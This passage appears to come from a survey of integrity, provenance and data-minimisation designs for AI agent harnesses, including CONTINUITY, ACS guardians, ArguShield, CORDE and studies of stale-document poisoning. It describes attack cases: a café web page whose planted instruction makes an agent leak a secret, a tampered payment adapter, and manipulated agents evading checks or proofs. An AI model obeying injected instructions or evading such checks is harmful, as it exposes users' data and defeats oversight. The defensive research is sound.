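Harnesses often change values for good reasons, such as looking up addresses, converting units or translating between data formats. After such a change the old digest no longer matches, so a checker that rejected every mismatch would block normal work. CONTINUITY therefore requires a transformation witness, a signed statement that links the value before the change to the value after it.

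In the payment case described earlier, an adapter replaced a merchant's alias with the attacker's bank account and validly signed the result. Adding a permit for that exact payment afterwards doesn't help, because the permit would name the attacker's account. The evidence for the change has to come from a source other than the component that made it.

Each component in CONTINUITY issues a receipt with the digests of its input and output and a list of the fields it changed. The verifier compares input and output itself and recomputes that list, so a component can't hide a change by leaving it out. For each changed field, the company must have declared in advance what kind of change is permissible. For an alias *v*, a resolved address *v′* and a witness *w*, the rule is

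*M*(*v*, *v′*, *w*) is true if *v* = *w*.alias, *v′* = *w*.resolved, *v* is a logical name and *v′* is a canonical address.

A trusted directory signs the witness, which also contains the digests of both values, the component, the user, the task and an expiry time. If the directory lists the merchant's real account and the adapter outputs a different one, the condition *v′* = *w*.resolved fails. The adapter can't forge a witness that satisfies the condition without the directory's key. The check would not catch an incorrect entry in the directory itself.

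The prototype implements only one relation, alias lookup, and others would need more careful rules. Suppose the invoice for 14,850 cents is in dollars and the company pays in euros at a rate of 0.90. The correct result is 13,365 euro cents. The witness would have to fix the rate, its date and the rounding, because if the component could choose the rate, it could produce almost any amount and still satisfy the rule.

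Summaries are harder to check, because no fixed rule can decide whether a model has summarized a document faithfully. Zheng and Yang's design can't certify a summary with such a rule, but it can stop the summary from gaining authority. Their "authority non-laundering" theorem assumes that every ordinary step preserves or reduces authority, and that only a verified grant can add any. It follows by induction that no sequence of model outputs, summaries, memory writes or format translations creates authority that the grants did not contain. CXI applies a similar rule to influence. Text that an outsider could write keeps that status through summaries and memory until a typed release permits a specific use. Both designs depend on every step preserving the source label.

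### What follows when a label is lost

Zheng and Yang's truncation theorem concerns a label or other field that disappears between two components. Let *E* be the complete record of a request and *D*(*E*) the correct decision about it. Let *q*(*E*) be the part that remains after a component drops field *f*. If the decision depends on *f*, there are two records *E* and *E′* such that

*q*(*E*) = *q*(*E′*) but *D*(*E*) ≠ *D*(*E′*).

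If a decision depends on *f*, then some pair of records differs only in *f* and requires different decisions. Without *f*, the two records are identical, so a deterministic checker that receives only the rest of the record must give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

Two requests to pay 14,850 cents to the same account may differ only in the source of the amount, which is a verified invoice in one and an unsigned memory file in the other. If an intermediate component drops the source label and passes on the rest, the next checker cannot tell the requests apart. Unless it recovers the label from an authenticated record, it must either reject both, which blocks a legitimate payment, or accept both, which lets an unsupported one through. Replacing the checker with a more capable model would not help, because the label would still be missing.

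Mathematically, this is little more than the definition of "depends on", but it is useful in practice because a designer can go through each handover in a system and ask whether a later decision needs something the handover removes. A related theorem covers fields that are still present but unprotected. If a field affects the outcome and neither the approval nor the final permit covers it, anyone who controls a step in between can change it without failing a check.

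The main theorem states that, if its assumptions hold, every protected effect has a valid chain of evidence, even if the model is hostile. It assumes that signatures and hashes are secure, the starting point is authenticated, components are compatible, changes are justified, and authority does not grow without explanation. The final permit must also match the exact action, the last check must use current policy, and no route to the outside may bypass the checks. The theorem covers the abstract design, and Zheng and Yang have not formally proved that their Python code implements it. Their prototype blocked every harmful action in their own fault-injection tests.

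### The gap between the manifest and the prompt

The truncation theorem also applies to CONTINUITY's own verifier, which receives the context manifest but not the prompt. Two prompts can therefore have the same manifest even if one of them also contains the note about the supplier, and the verifier has to treat them alike. Failing closed does not solve this, because the verifier would have to reject every prompt.

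Zheng and Yang's prototype is not connected to a production harness and doesn't prove that it captures the whole context. They list this as a limitation and leave coverage to the surrounding software. Their design assumes that the harness doesn't silently add text from an attacker. The tests ran no language model, so they could not measure how often this would happen.

The checks on individual fields limit the damage. If the undeclared note leads the purchasing agent to propose an order for 8,000 euros, a root grant with a limit of 5,000 would still block it. But the note could also decide the choice between two approved suppliers whose offers are both within the limit. That order would pass, and an auditor reading the manifest would find no record of the note. The gap therefore matters most where the model exercises judgment and where its output is advice to a person, because advice may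 involve no structured action to check.

*Beyond Object Validation* states the same dependence for sets of files that agents publish. Its guarantee holds only if the manifest declares every file and relation that the checks need, and if the published bytes are the ones the validator checked. The design freezes a package before the final verification, and any later change sends it back to the start. A harness could treat prompts the same way, but it would have to repeat the check before every model call, since each tool result lengthens the prompt.

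### How a harness could achieve coverage

One approach is to register text when it enters the context. Concord, the system by Liu and colleagues, already does this for tool results. It records each result's source, version and exact position in the conversation, and can find affected passages held by other agents. For full coverage, a harness would also have to register system messages, project notes, memories and its own templates.

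Registration alone doesn't stop a forgotten piece of code from appending a line afterwards. A stricter harness would let a single function build the prompt, with manifest entries as its only input. A checker could then run the same function on the same entries and compare the result with the request that the harness is about to send:

*H*(build(*manifest*)) = *H*(*prompt*)

An extra sentence changes the digest on the right, so the comparison fails and the harness doesn't send the request. The checker must take the prompt from the outgoing request, for example at a network gateway, because a copy supplied by the assembly code might lack the extra sentence. The builder must also be deterministic, and its version must be recorded. *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* already names its renderer, the program that turns records into output, in each manifest's header.

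The entries could come from signed packages. *Beyond the Document* describes a package that keeps the readable document separate from the facts and conclusions prepared for agents, the evidence behind them and the rules for their use. A manifest lists the hashes of the contents, and both the producer and an approver supply signature files. Sulpovar and colleagues designed ContextNest's vaults for the same purpose, to give agents a source of approved text. If a harness draws only on such collections, an undeclared file can't enter the context through the normal route. This restriction is hard to meet, though, because an agent also needs the user's latest message and fresh tool results, which nobody has packaged or approved in advance.

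*Beyond the Document* adds that an author can declare a source without this verifying that the work was done as described. A package might list the accounting system as the source of figures that someone typed in by hand. Full coverage would guarantee that each passage has a declared source, but not that the declaration is true.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) secures the stored state from which a harness builds its prompts, including conversation history and intermediate results. Each state belongs to a named user or agent, only that owner may update it, and every update extends a hash chain. The system rejects any request whose sequence number doesn't match the current state, so an attacker can't replay an old one. These rules would at least show who wrote the note about the supplier. But the paper distinguishes this stored state from the model's context window, so the system doesn't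 protect the step that copies text into the prompt.

### Records of what went into a prompt

Other designs keep a human-readable record of each context. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their employer, iFLYTEK. The system divides long projects into steps and prepares a "context bundle" for each step, which contains the objective, the accepted facts and decisions, the constraints, the source records and a list of information that must be left out. For each source, the bundle can store its type, identity and sensitivity, whether the system included or redacted it, and why it was selected.

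The design comes close to requiring a declared source for everything the model sees. Every factual record that the system copies into a step's input must include the kind of source and an identifier or version. The requirement doesn't cover instructions or templates, and the model receives a summary of the bundle, not the bundle itself. The stored link therefore shows which bundle the system used, but not that every sentence in the prompt came from it.

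Nie and colleagues found code for the requirement in their product but did not test it. Their experiment switched off the context bundles and passed accepted results from step to step in packages with fixed hashes. AstronOS completed 14 of 15 three-stage planning tasks correctly, compared with 2 of 15 when the model received the full history instead. Because the bundles were off, this result does not show whether they list everything the model saw.

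The AOS architecture of Sharma and Shah has the same aim at a more abstract level. An operator should be able to see which context and memory records influenced a decision, where they came from and how fresh they were. Freshness also affects a confidence measure that can make the system retry, escalate or stop. Sharma and Shah leave the formula for this measure to a later specification, which they have not yet published.

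For the purchasing agent, a record with fields of these kinds might look like this:

```
source:         supplier record 2217, version 31
source digest:  40be…97
text supplied:  "approved: yes"
position:       bytes 2210 to 2223
redacted:       all fields except approval status
reason:         supplier check for ticket 881
valid until:    14:05
```

A checker can use the position to test coverage, and the harness can use the deadline to determine when to reread the supplier record. An auditor can also see that the harness withheld the bank details deliberately. The audit log should not contain those details, since everyone with access to it could then read them.

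### What the protocol standards carry

Much of an agent's context comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting harnesses to tools and data sources. Its schema lets a server annotate an object with its intended audience, its priority and the date it was last changed. All three annotations are optional and none holds a digest, so a server can follow the schema without supplying the information a manifest entry needs. The harness can compute a digest of what it receives, but this identifies only what the server sent, not the source document.

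The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of the client's capabilities, and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. That should make it easier to record one digest for the tool definitions, which are part of the context, and to notice when they change. A guide to the release candidate, mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes a `ttlMs` field that lets a server set how long clients may cache a resource. A harness could use this expiry time as a freshness deadline.

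The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs the exchange between a harness and a server, but not what the harness does with the result, which other files it adds or how it arranges the prompt. Zheng and Yang suggest an MCP extension that would send their evidence alongside tool calls, and the MCP blog lists a formal framework for extensions as a new feature of the July specification. CONTINUITY is not yet integrated with MCP.

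The Agent Control Standard (ACS) comes closer to the harness. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community for AI security, announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. The project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as a common way for agent platforms to offer hooks, points at which outside software can enforce a policy. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, is a separate specification in which "manifest" means a file that defines how to apply policies.

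Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard (ACS), as written in a pull request, has a mandatory core and optional profiles. Under the core, a separate program called a guardian receives reports of the agent's steps and can allow, deny or modify each step. The core doesn't require information about the source of individual fields. The provenance profile adds this information by recording an identifier, an origin and, where applicable, the items from which a value was derived. A guardian may refuse to work with an agent that doesn't support this profile.

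The core includes a hash chain of the session's steps but only recommends including a digest of each request's content. Without that digest, the chain commits to information about the steps but not to the text they carried. The audit profile makes the digest mandatory and requires the canonical form defined in RFC 8785.

ACS defines sixteen hooks. The minimum set covers the start and end of a session, the user's message or other trigger, tool calls and their results, and the agent's response. It omits the hooks for retrieving documents, reading from memory, and the moments before and after compaction. The standard recommends the hooks outside the minimum set where the harness can observe the event. A platform could therefore meet the minimum even if its agent loads the note about the supplier from memory and the guardian receives no report of it.

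Even the full list has no hook for the model call, when the harness sends the finished prompt. A guardian that receives all sixteen kinds of report could assemble a good manifest of what entered the session, but it would still need the bytes of the prompt to check that the manifest covers everything in it. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes adding the provenance of memories to the record of each completed action. An auditor could then trace the order back to a declared memory, but a memory that the harness never declared would be missing from this record too.

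## Designs that pass on only what the task needs

The supplier record sent to the purchasing agent passed both the freshness check and the source check, but it also included the supplier's bank details. To catch that leak, a checker needs a rule for how much information the task requires.

### A definition of minimal disclosure

A disclosure is minimal if it contains the fewest fields, in the least detail, that still let the recipient do its task or reach the same decision. To reduce a record, a system therefore removes as many fields as possible and then makes the remaining ones as coarse as the purpose allows. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) describes these two steps for web services.

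Antignac, Sands and Schneider (2016), in *Data Minimisation*, make the idea exact. They represent the task as a function *p* from inputs to outputs. A minimiser *m* is a function that processes the input first, and it must satisfy

*p*(*m*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) and *m*(*m*(*x*)) = *m*(*x*) for every input *x*.

The first condition keeps the result of the task unchanged, and the second requires *m* to remove everything it is going to remove in one pass. A function that passes on the whole input meets both conditions, so the definition also needs a way to compare minimisers. After seeing *m*(*x*), the recipient knows only that the input belongs to the set

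*K*(*m*, *x*) = { *y* | *m*(*y*) = *m*(*x*) }.

The larger this set, the less the recipient has learned. A minimiser is best if, for every input, its set contains every other minimiser's set.

In Antignac and colleagues' example, a program grants benefits to employees who earn less than 10,000. A best minimiser replaces every salary below 10,000 with 0 and every other salary with 10,000, without changing the program's answers. An operator who secretly runs a second program on the minimised data learns nothing beyond the answer to the legitimate question. Every task has a best minimiser, but no procedure can compute it for every task.

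A program that can read all the purchasing agent's sources needs to pass on only one bit, "order" or "ask a manager". If the supplier database and the ticket system reduce their data separately, each has to send its own bit. The recipient then learns why an order failed, which it didn't need to know to make the decision. Antignac and colleagues prove that, in general, separate sources may have to reveal more than a combined one.

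Nobody can prove that a language model will reach the same decision from less information, because it is not a fixed function. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) instead test how the model performs with less. Their method can keep each sensitive item in a prompt, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. It searches for the most private version of the prompt that still produces an answer of the required quality, starting from the most heavily reduced version and restoring detail one step at a time until the answer passes.

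The minimum disclosure depended on the model receiving the prompt. On open-ended prompts, the search could delete 85.7% of the sensitive items for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model may therefore have to disclose more to it. The search can't serve as a filter in front of an outside model, because it needs that model's answer to the full prompt for comparison. When Zhou and colleagues had models predict the minimum directly, the models often made an item vaguer when they could have deleted it.

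### Why the task has to come first

The function *p* appears in both the definition and the comparison, so "minimal" has no definite meaning until the task is specified. This is difficult with an agent because it chooses its next step after reading its context, while the harness has to reduce that context before the agent reads it. For example, "Approved: yes" is enough to place an order, but if the same agent must later send the supplier a complaint, it needs an address that the harness has withheld. The harness can either pass on everything in case it becomes useful, or supply the minimum for each step and let the agent request more for a stated purpose.

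*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes a design for agents that ask each other for their users' personal data. The user's side should release only the smallest authorized part of the data that answers the request. What it releases depends on the requester, the requester's relationship to the user, the purpose and the query.

A reduced value, unlike raw data, can also go out of date when the rule used to compute it changes. Suppose the harness passes on "within the limit: yes" for the order of 4,800 euros, and the finance department then lowers the limit to 3,000. The ticket has not changed and its digest still matches, but the answer is now wrong. The manifest entry for such an answer therefore needs digests of both the rule and the data.

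### Field-tier minimization

The simplest way to fix the task in advance is a table. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes one from Oswal's own product, which a few organizations use in private pilots. Before an agent acts, software running beside it requests permission from a separate service. The service applies the company's policy and writes its decision to a log that nobody can edit or delete from. If the request contains a patient's name, the log will keep that name for years.

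For each type of action, the table assigns every field to a tier. "Policy" fields reach the service unchanged. "Derived" fields reach it only in reduced form, because the full value would identify a person or record. "Payload" fields do not reach it at all. Oswal's worked example is an email:

| Field | Full value | Tier | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `Jane.Doe@Customer.COM` | Derived | Domain: `customer.com` |
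| Subject | `patient 778812 discharge summary` | Payload | Nothing |
| Body size | 2048 bytes | Policy | 2048 bytes |
| Attachments | Two file digests | Derived | Count: 2 |

The client software converts the full set of values to canonical form, computes its SHA-256 digest, and then reduces the fields. It sends the digest and the reduced values to the service, which can apply a rule such as "this agent may email customer.com" without being told who Jane Doe is. The log receives the decision and the digest. The recipient still gets the complete email, because the table limits only what the service and the log receive.

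The order of the steps matters because companies change their minds about what is sensitive. A digest of the full values stays valid even if the table changes, and a company can introduce the table long after it has started the log. If the digest covered the reduced values instead, an auditor would need the table as it stood on the day of each entry to interpret the log.

Two defaults limit the damage from an incomplete table. The client drops any field that the table does not mention, and it does not substitute a similar reduction for one it lacks. In Oswal's reference set of five action types, 11 of the 19 fields cross unchanged, 6 cross in reduced form and 2 never cross. One reduced field is the payee of a payment, which becomes a yes-or-no answer on whether the payee is on the company's list. The purchasing agent's manifest prescribed the same form for the supplier record.

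The reductions themselves can fail. An early version shortened file paths by replacing parts that looked like identifiers, but it missed `patient-record-778812`, which is neither a pure number nor in a standard identifier format. A test caught the error by searching the entire output for the sensitive value. Checking only the expected field could have missed it. Oswal's fix drops the last part of every path, so the reduction doesn't have to recognize every format an identifier might take, but policies can no longer distinguish file types.

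Changing the table is risky too. If an administrator moves the subject line from "payload" to "policy", the permanent log will record the subject of every later email, and no action will be rejected to alert anyone to the change. Oswal addresses this with an optional floor on the customer's side that can only reduce what leaves, but it is off by default.

The table is fixed for each field and action, so it cannot mark a field as sensitive only when the recipient is outside the company. The service also cannot verify that the client reduced the values correctly. A faulty client could report `customer.com` while sending the email to another domain, and the service would approve the email because it never sees the address. The client sends a digest of the table it applied, so the service can detect an outdated table, but not a correct table applied wrongly.

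### Deciding for each value and recipient

A fixed table can match values to recipients only if somebody has foreseen each combination. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) checks each value in the model's proposed tool call separately before the call is sent. The software looks for the value's source, estimates whether the user's current request needs it, and determines whether the tool is a suitable recipient. Under fixed rules, it then sends values that pass all three tests, holds back plausible ones until the user confirms them, and removes the rest. For example, a phone number that the user typed for the current booking would go through, while the same number copied from a stored profile would wait for confirmation.

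Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without it, the models sent many values that needed the user's confirmation or should have stayed private, and did so without asking: 84% of them on ordinary tasks and 76% on high-risk ones. ArguShield reduced those shares to 9% and 6%. When the prompt instead told the models to protect privacy, they leaked about as little or less, but completed only 48 to 87% of the tasks. With ArguShield they completed about 97% when a simulated user said yes to every question, and about 93% when that user always said no. Real users might approve requests without reading them.

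This flexibility makes ArguShield's decisions harder to verify than those of field-tier minimization, where an auditor can read the table. ArguShield's final rules are just as fixed, but they depend on relevance estimates that can be wrong when the request is vague. ArguShield also covers only the inputs of tool calls, not messages to other agents or shared memory.

### Digests that give away what they hide

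Field-tier minimization replaces the subject line in the log with a digest. Anyone who sees the digest can test a guess at the hidden value by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. If the value is a four-digit code, an attacker needs at most 10,000 tries, which take a laptop a fraction of a second. A yes-or-no answer takes at most two tries, and a payment of between 1 and 1,000,000 cents takes at most a million. Digests of single values are convenient for checking freshness and sources, but the values behind them are the easiest to guess.

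Oswal's digest covers all the values of an action together, so an attacker has to guess them all at once. But a colleague who knows the recipient, the attachments and the usual wording of the subject line only has to guess the six-digit patient number. The log also records the size of the full values, which rules out some candidates. Oswal lists as an advantage that an auditor who holds the original values can confirm them exactly, but an attacker can check guesses the same way.

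The repair is to add a salt, a random string that nobody can guess, before hashing:

*d* = *H*(*s* ‖ *v*)

Here *v* is the value, *s* is the salt and ‖ joins them end to end. With a salt of 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try each of the 10,000 codes with each of 2¹²⁸ salts, which is infeasible. To reveal the value later, its holder sends *v* and *s*, and the recipient recomputes *d*. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It hides the value until the holder reveals it, and the holder cannot substitute a different value.

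The salt must stay secret until then, unlike the salts in password databases, which serve another purpose and are stored next to the digests. Each value also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt to open one value would expose the others to guessing. Somebody has to store the salts, and if a company loses one, no auditor can check that entry again. A company can also delete a salt on purpose, so that nobody can use the digest in the permanent log to test a guess.

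### Selective disclosure from a signed record

A recipient cannot use the supplier record's signature to check the words "approved: yes", because their digest differs from the record's. The internet standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) solves this with salted digests of individual fields.

The standard has three parties: an issuer, a holder and a verifier. For the supplier record, the issuer would be the department that maintains the supplier list, the holder the harness, and the verifier whoever receives the answer. The issuer writes each field as a short list:

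```
["<random salt>", "approved", true]
```

The issuer computes a digest of each list, puts the digests in a document in place of the fields, and signs the document. The holder receives the document and all the lists. To disclose the approval, the holder passes on the signed document and only the list above. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the list and looks for the result among the signed digests. The verifier sees the bank details only as a digest with an unknown salt. The names of the hidden fields also stay secret, and the issuer can add meaningless digests to disguise how many there are.

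Because the issuer signed the approval as a separate field, the harness needs no transformation witness to justify the reduction. But the harness can only omit fields, not make them less precise. In one of the standard's examples, the issuer signs a whole address as one field, so a holder who wants to show the country has to show the street as well. Similarly, if an issuer signs the amount of an order but not whether it is below 5,000, the holder has to reveal the exact amount or nothing about it.

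Any recipient can remove further lists before forwarding the document, which is useful when each agent in a chain needs less than the one before. Without further protection, the recipient can also forward it to anyone. The standard therefore offers key binding, an option that lets a verifier require a new signature from the holder covering the selected fields, the intended recipient and a one-time number.

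The signed document is the same at every presentation, so two verifiers can compare what they received and tell that they have seen the same record, even if the holder disclosed no fields. A holder can use a different copy with new salts for each verifier, but the issuer can still recognize all the copies if a verifier cooperates. BBS+ signatures prevent this linking by letting the holder derive a new proof from the signature for each presentation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies them to certificates that list an agent's permitted tools. Creating a proof took about 14.7 milliseconds and verifying it took 13.8, compared with 0.097 for verifying an ordinary signature. The paper recommends ordinary signatures for routine use within one organization.

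These designs do not keep the record current. A signed "approved" stays valid until the document expires, even if the company drops the supplier the next day. Under the standard, issuers cannot let holders hide the expiry date. A verifier can ask the issuer whether the document is still good, but asking may reveal to the issuer where the holder is using it.

### Zero-knowledge predicate proofs

A holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to answer a question that the issuer did not foresee. The proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) builds a system in which agents exchange such proofs. For example, one agent prepares a client's order for $7.35 million, and a risk agent needs to know only whether the order is within the $10 million limit. Today the first agent would either send the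 amount or assert that the order complies, and an attacker who has manipulated the agent can make it assert anything.

The proof starts with a commitment to the amount *v*:

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are fixed points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is a random number that serves as a salt. Unlike a salted digest, this commitment permits arithmetic. The verifier takes the public limit and computes limit·*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to the difference between the limit and the amount, without knowing the amount or the difference. The prover then shows that the amount and the difference both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. In cents, the amount is 735,000,000 and the difference is 265,000,000, so both proofs succeed. For an order of 12.5 million dollars, the difference would be negative. This arithmetic turns a negative number into an enormous positive one, which falls outside the range, so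 the proof for the difference would be impossible.

The proof also includes a one-time number, the order's identifier and the rule's version, so nobody can reuse it for another order. The policy team signs each rule's definition, because otherwise a manipulated agent could register a limit of 20 million and truthfully prove that it complies.

On one ordinary processor core, a 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify, and it was 608 bytes long. A limit needs two ranges, so the complete check should take somewhat longer, but it is still short compared with a call to a language model. An older, simpler method Gopalakrishna also implemented took about three quarters of a second for each step.

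The verifier learns one bit from each check. If it could choose the limit freely, it could halve the range of possible amounts each time and determine any 32-bit amount in 32 checks. Restricting agents to the signed rules prevents this as long as the list contains few limits. Observers can still see which rule an agent invoked and when, so a burst of checks on order limits reveals that somebody is trading. The method also works only for conditions that a program can state in arithmetic, which excludes judgments such as whether a message is appropriate for a client.

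The most serious weakness is what Gopalakrishna calls the source-integrity gap. The proof shows that the number in the commitment is below the limit, but not that the number came from the order system. An agent with an order for $12.5 million can commit to $7 million and produce a valid proof. Cryptography cannot detect the substitution, because the committed number is in fact below the limit.

One remedy is to run the proving software next to the order system, which signs the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. Where that isn't possible, the order system can give the agent the amount with a signature that covers it. That agent is then the only one that sees the amount.

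Gopalakrishna also proposes running the prover in an enclave, a part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement identifying that program. The statement includes a digest of the commitment, and the proof includes a digest of the statement, so an attacker cannot combine a genuine statement with someone else's proof. In the tests, a mock authority signed the statements instead of real hardware. Even a genuine statement identifies only the program, which could have received a false amount, so the enclave would need its own encrypted connection to the order system. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but did not measure it.

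A similar proof could fix the weakness in field-tier minimization. Oswal would like the client to prove that the reduced values follow from the values behind the digest, but has not built this because text operations are hard to express efficiently in such proofs. The proof would stop a client from reporting the wrong domain for the values it hashed, but not from hashing invented values, because the source-integrity gap applies here too.

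### Declaring each transfer before it happens

Some tasks require an agent to send private details out, and no filter catches every transfer the agent shouldn't make. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system, CORDE, that makes every transfer visible to the user afterwards. CORDE runs the model and the agent in a protected virtual machine whose memory the service provider cannot read. Before any data derived from a user's input leaves the machine, the system must record the exact content, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can inspect.

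The system first sends the declaration to a log service in a separate protected machine, and it sends the data only after receiving confirmation that the log entry is permanent. The programming library enforces this order by wrapping user data in a type that the sending functions do not accept. A successful declaration returns a different type, which the program can send only once and only to the declared recipient.

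In Shiina and colleagues' demonstration, a user tells the agent a secret reference number and asks it not to pass the number on. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains an instruction to open a second address with the secret attached, and the agent follows it. The agent's reply mentions only the opening hours, but the log contains the full address of the second request, including the secret. The logged reason for the request is "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit any request, so the user can recognize the leak only from the request's content.

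The provider operates the log, so the design has to prevent it from removing entries unnoticed. Each user's entries are numbered consecutively, and the log service signs the latest number whenever the user asks for the list, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Before sending any data, the user's software also checks that the agent writes to the same log that the user will later read, because a provider could otherwise keep two logs. These checks rely on the processor's protection and on someone having reviewed the published software. They also assume that the provider won't hide data in coded messages, which would leave a record that the user might not understand. If the log service fails completely, users notice that their records are unavailable but cannot get them back.

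On 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, declarations added 0.44% to the average task time. All 13,402 tool requests that reached the apps matched a declaration. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, while tasks lasted two and a half minutes because the model was slow, so declarations would take up a larger share of the time with a faster model.

CORDE and field-tier minimization differ on whether logs should contain sensitive values. Oswal leaves them out because auditors and other outsiders will read the log. Shiina and colleagues record them in full, encrypted, because the reader is the user they belong to, and a log without the secret could not have revealed the leak. However, the user has to read the log to notice a leak. The agents in the AppWorld test made about 18 tool calls per task, so someone who delegates ten tasks a day would have about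 180 declarations to read.

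## Experiments with outdated context

Researchers test the effects of outdated context in two main ways. Some put old and new versions of the same facts into a collection and count the wrong answers. Others change a source while an agent is working. Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use invented documents, files or databases.

### Old versions in a search index

Sulpovar and colleagues tested ContextNest, their version-control system for documents, on a made-up collection of technical standards and instructions. For six documents they wrote an archived version that contradicted the current one on five facts, and they asked one question about each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 30 questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers against the current documents. The model received its documents in one of three ways:

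| Source of the documents | Answers passed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest, published versions only | 97% (29 of 30) | 215 |
| Keyword search, archived versions included | 93% (28 of 30) | 655 |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 90% (27 of 30) | 725 |

The gaps amount to one or two questions. The index with old versions also did better than the clean one, which could not happen if outdated documents were the main cause of the failures. The totals therefore do not measure the effect of outdated documents.

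The index with archived versions failed on two questions, and only one of these failures was a stale answer, although all 30 questions were designed to provoke one. That question asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use. The current standard prescribes a published format, RFC 7807, while the archived version describes a home-made scheme. The search that included archived versions returned the old standard and two unrelated documents, and the model confidently described the old scheme. The other question asked what defines a SEV1 incident. Both keyword searches missed the right document, and the model correctly replied that its context did not contain the answer.

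ContextNest found the incident document because its query included the tags "runbook" and "incident". So the test also compares tagged queries with free-text search, a difference unrelated to versions. In a smaller run on a collection without old versions, keyword search passed nine of ten questions and ContextNest passed eight. ContextNest's clearest advantage in both runs was supplying about a third as much text.

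*StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, scores these two kinds of failure separately. Its contamination score rises when outdated versions appear among the top search results next to the current one, and another score records whether the current version is there at all. The contamination score is misleading on its own, because a search that returns only outdated versions has no conflicting results and so gets a perfect score of zero. In the case of the wrong answer about error formats, the search returned the archived standard without the current one, so only the second score would have revealed the problem.

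Sulpovar and colleagues also tested whether the same query returns the same documents each time, which matters to an auditor who wants to reconstruct a decision. They generated 1,060 documents from ten templates and ran each of 50 queries 20 times with each search method. They compared results by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both result sets divided by the number in either. ContextNest and keyword search scored a perfect 1.0 on every query. A search by similarity of meaning that used an approximate index returned varying results on 40 of the 50 queries. Its mean score was 0.611, and its worst was 0.21.

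Each search returned three documents, so two results that share two of them score 0.5. The mean therefore corresponds to about one changed document in three. The experiment deliberately created some of this variation by rebuilding the index every five repetitions with the documents in a different order. It shows what a company may see after rebuilding its index, but it does not measure freshness, because a keyword search can return the same outdated policy 20 times in a row.

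### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests the effect of outdated context more directly, using a collection of 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The experiment counts only questions that a model answers correctly without any document. It then gives the model one genuine but outdated document and measures how often the answer becomes wrong. Supplying the document directly removes the search failures that made the ContextNest results harder to interpret.

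A single outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama models and 37% of those from Qwen models. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models also followed matching up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they trusted documents too readily, whether old or new. These were older open-weight models, but in a stress test of the newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

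For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer, using one date when the document still applied and one after it had been replaced. The models could see both dates but changed their answers only slightly. Stating explicitly when the old rule stopped applying worked far better. The larger Qwen model then switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

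This suggests that putting a date next to each item is a poor way for a harness to warn the model. A line such as "in force until 31 March" should work better, at least with large models, but the harness can only write it if somebody has recorded when the old version stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher in the search, which reduced the overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points where the dates were accurate.

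The test was easier than the purchasing agent's task in one respect, because the models already knew the right answer. The agent never saw its company's spending limit in training, so if it receives last year's policy, it has no prior knowledge to check the policy against.

### Code searches during an update

Shi tested for answers that combine facts from before and after an edit. He made five kinds of edit, such as renaming, moving or deleting a function, to a copy of the web framework Gin. He repeated each edit 30 times and queried his tool, Codetrip, immediately afterwards. Codetrip gave two faulty responses in 150 updates when it combined live files with an older graph, and none in another 150 when each response had to use a single revision.

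Two failures without the rule and none with it are weak evidence that the rule helps. If the rule made no difference, two failures among the 300 updates would both fall in the unprotected group about a quarter of the time. Both failures also occurred less than a millisecond after the edit. An agent that takes several seconds to choose its next query after editing a file would usually query after that moment has passed, although a colleague's edit could still coincide with a query.

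Shi's comparison with two other tools is stronger evidence. He ran the rename 30 times each on Codetrip, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp. Codetrip never returned a mixed answer, while the other two returned one in all 30 trials before they caught up with the edit. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and the results show that the fault occurs in software Shi did not write.

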